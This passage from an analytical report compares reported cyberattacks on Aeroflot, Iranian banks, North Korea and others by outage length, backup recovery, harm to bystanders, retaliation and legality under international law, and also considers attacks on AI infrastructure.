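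An investigation by the Russian outlet The Bell, summarised in Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia's flagship airline* (2025), gives a more reliable picture. It found that the hackers tried to wipe roughly 10,000 workstations and largely succeeded in disabling the network that staff logged in to. Aeroflot cancelled another 53 flights the next morning and said that afternoon that its schedule was back to normal, but employees spent months assigning pilots and doing other tasks by hand. The cancellations cost at least 260 million rubles ($3.3 million), and estimates of the total damage run to tens of millions of dollars. The airline had spent about $10.8 million on cybersecurity the year before.

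### How long the damage lasted

| Target and date | Claimed or reported attacker | Best evidence | Duration | Known lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz centrifuges, found 2010 | United States and Israel | Analysts' estimates of the damage | Months | About 1,000 machines, since replaced |
| North Korea's internet, December 2014 | Several hacker groups, unproven | Routing data | 9.5 hours at most | None |
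| North Korean military intelligence, 2017 | United States | Unnamed US officials | About 8 days | None |
| Internet Research Agency, 2018 | United States | Accounts from both sides | Several days | Disputed loss of data |
| North Korean websites, January 2022 | P4x | Outside observers, recordings | About 6 hours at a time | None |
| Bank Sepah, June 2025 | Predatory Sparrow | Supplier's account, press | 3 days for cards, 10 or more for other services | Unclear |
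| Nobitex, June 2025 | Predatory Sparrow | Company's confirmation | Unclear | Over $90 million lost |
| Aeroflot, July 2025 | Silent Crow, Cyber Partisans | Prosecutors, The Bell | About 2 days for flights, months for office work | Leaked data |
| Iranian communications, early 2026 | United States and Israel | Attackers' statements | Hours to days | Unknown |
| Four Iranian banks, June 2026 | Nobody named | Iranian officials | About a day for two banks | None reported |

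In general, flooding a link has caused hours of outage, while destroying systems has caused days or weeks. The main exception is the 2017 operation, which reportedly lasted eight days without destroying anything. An attacker can block a link for as long as it keeps up the flood, so a patient government could do so for weeks, but the connection recovers almost as soon as the flood stops. After a destructive attack, the outage lasts until the victim rebuilds, even if the hackers have left.

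Victims also restored their most important service long before everything else, so a single figure for the length of an outage can be misleading. Sepah's cards worked again a week before the date Amouzegar gives for full recovery, and Aeroflot's planes were flying on schedule while its staff still did office work by hand.

The evidence that no capability disappeared for good is limited, because the public cases mostly involve large organisations with money, contractors and a state that wanted them running. A small company or secret laboratory might never recover, and nobody outside would hear about it.

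Most of these attacks damaged data and software but left the machines usable. The exception is Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges that Iran could replace by making its own. Iran can't make AI chips, so it would struggle to replace a few hundred of them if hackers physically ruined them, but there is no public example of such an attack. Even the airstrike on Sharif University, which destroyed hardware, put the national AI platform out of service for only about eleven weeks.

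### What backups can restore

Bank Sepah's complete second data center failed along with the first. The bank's partial offline copies were more useful because hackers can't reach a disk that isn't plugged in. Aeroflot also had backups, but its engineers often couldn't tell which were safe, since any of them might have contained the attackers' software.

A finished AI model would be easier to restore after a cyberattack than a bank's records. The records change with every payment, so a backup is soon out of date, while a model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it. One large offline disk can hold the trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4, and an operator using an open-weight model could also download it again. The operator would still have to clean or replace the servers and reinstall the software, which would probably take days. An attack during a training run could do more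 harm if it also destroyed the saved copies of the unfinished model.

### Harm to bystanders and retaliation

Most of the people affected were not the intended targets. The attack on Bank Sepah may have disrupted petrol stations that relied on the bank for payments, at a time when people were fleeing Tehran. The Aeroflot attack affected tens of thousands of passengers. An attack on an AI service in a shared data center would carry the same risk, because the service's network equipment might also serve a hospital or a payment system.

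Iran has retaliated with its own cyberattacks, although it is hard to say for which attack. NDTV writes that Stuxnet pushed Iran to strengthen its cyber programme. In 2012, hackers working for Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In November 2026, investigators suspected Iranian involvement in attacks that locked small-town American water operators out of their control systems and heated supermarket refrigerators in Europe to as much as 49 degrees Celsius. By then Iran had also been bombed for months, which gave it a much stronger motive than any cyberattack. One US official called Iran's hacking "definitely part of warfare that keeps going", and officials expected it to continue even after a peace deal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*).

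Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Congress in November that Iranian attacks on industrial sites had historically been local and caused minimal damage, but he warned that poorly protected systems could suffer far worse (Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026).

A government could also retaliate for something that wasn't an attack. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that when American banks and air traffic systems failed that month, officials had to explain that maintenance and technical changes were the cause, not Iran. Hurel warns that loosely controlled hacker groups make it hard to know whether a state ordered an attack. In a crisis, Tehran or Moscow might blame Washington for the work of someone like P4x.

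### The uncertain law

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, but it doesn't specify when a cyber operation counts as force. The usual test compares the operation's effects with those of a conventional weapon. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that Stuxnet was a use of force. It records disagreement over whether Stuxnet was also an "armed attack", which would have given Iran a right to self-defence.

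An outage of a few hours almost certainly falls below that level, and governments disagree about whether it is illegal. France holds that a cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty if it has effects on that country's territory. Britain has argued that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty in this way. On that view, the American operation against the Internet Research Agency would be unlawful only if it broke another rule, such as the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs.

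During a war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Bank Sepah pays soldiers, but it also serves ordinary customers, and lawyers disagree on whether erasing a civilian bank's data counts as an attack on a civilian object. A private hacker has less legal protection than a state. US law generally forbids breaking into or disabling other people's computers, with no exception for revenge, so besides provoking a nuclear-armed state, P4x took a legal risk at home.

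The US government has become more open about such operations. Lawfare notes that President Trump took credit for a blackout in Caracas during the January 2026 US raid on Venezuela, and that Caine then spoke publicly about the operations in Iran. Open admissions make it easier to hold a state responsible, but also make it harder for the target's government to play down an attack and avoid responding.
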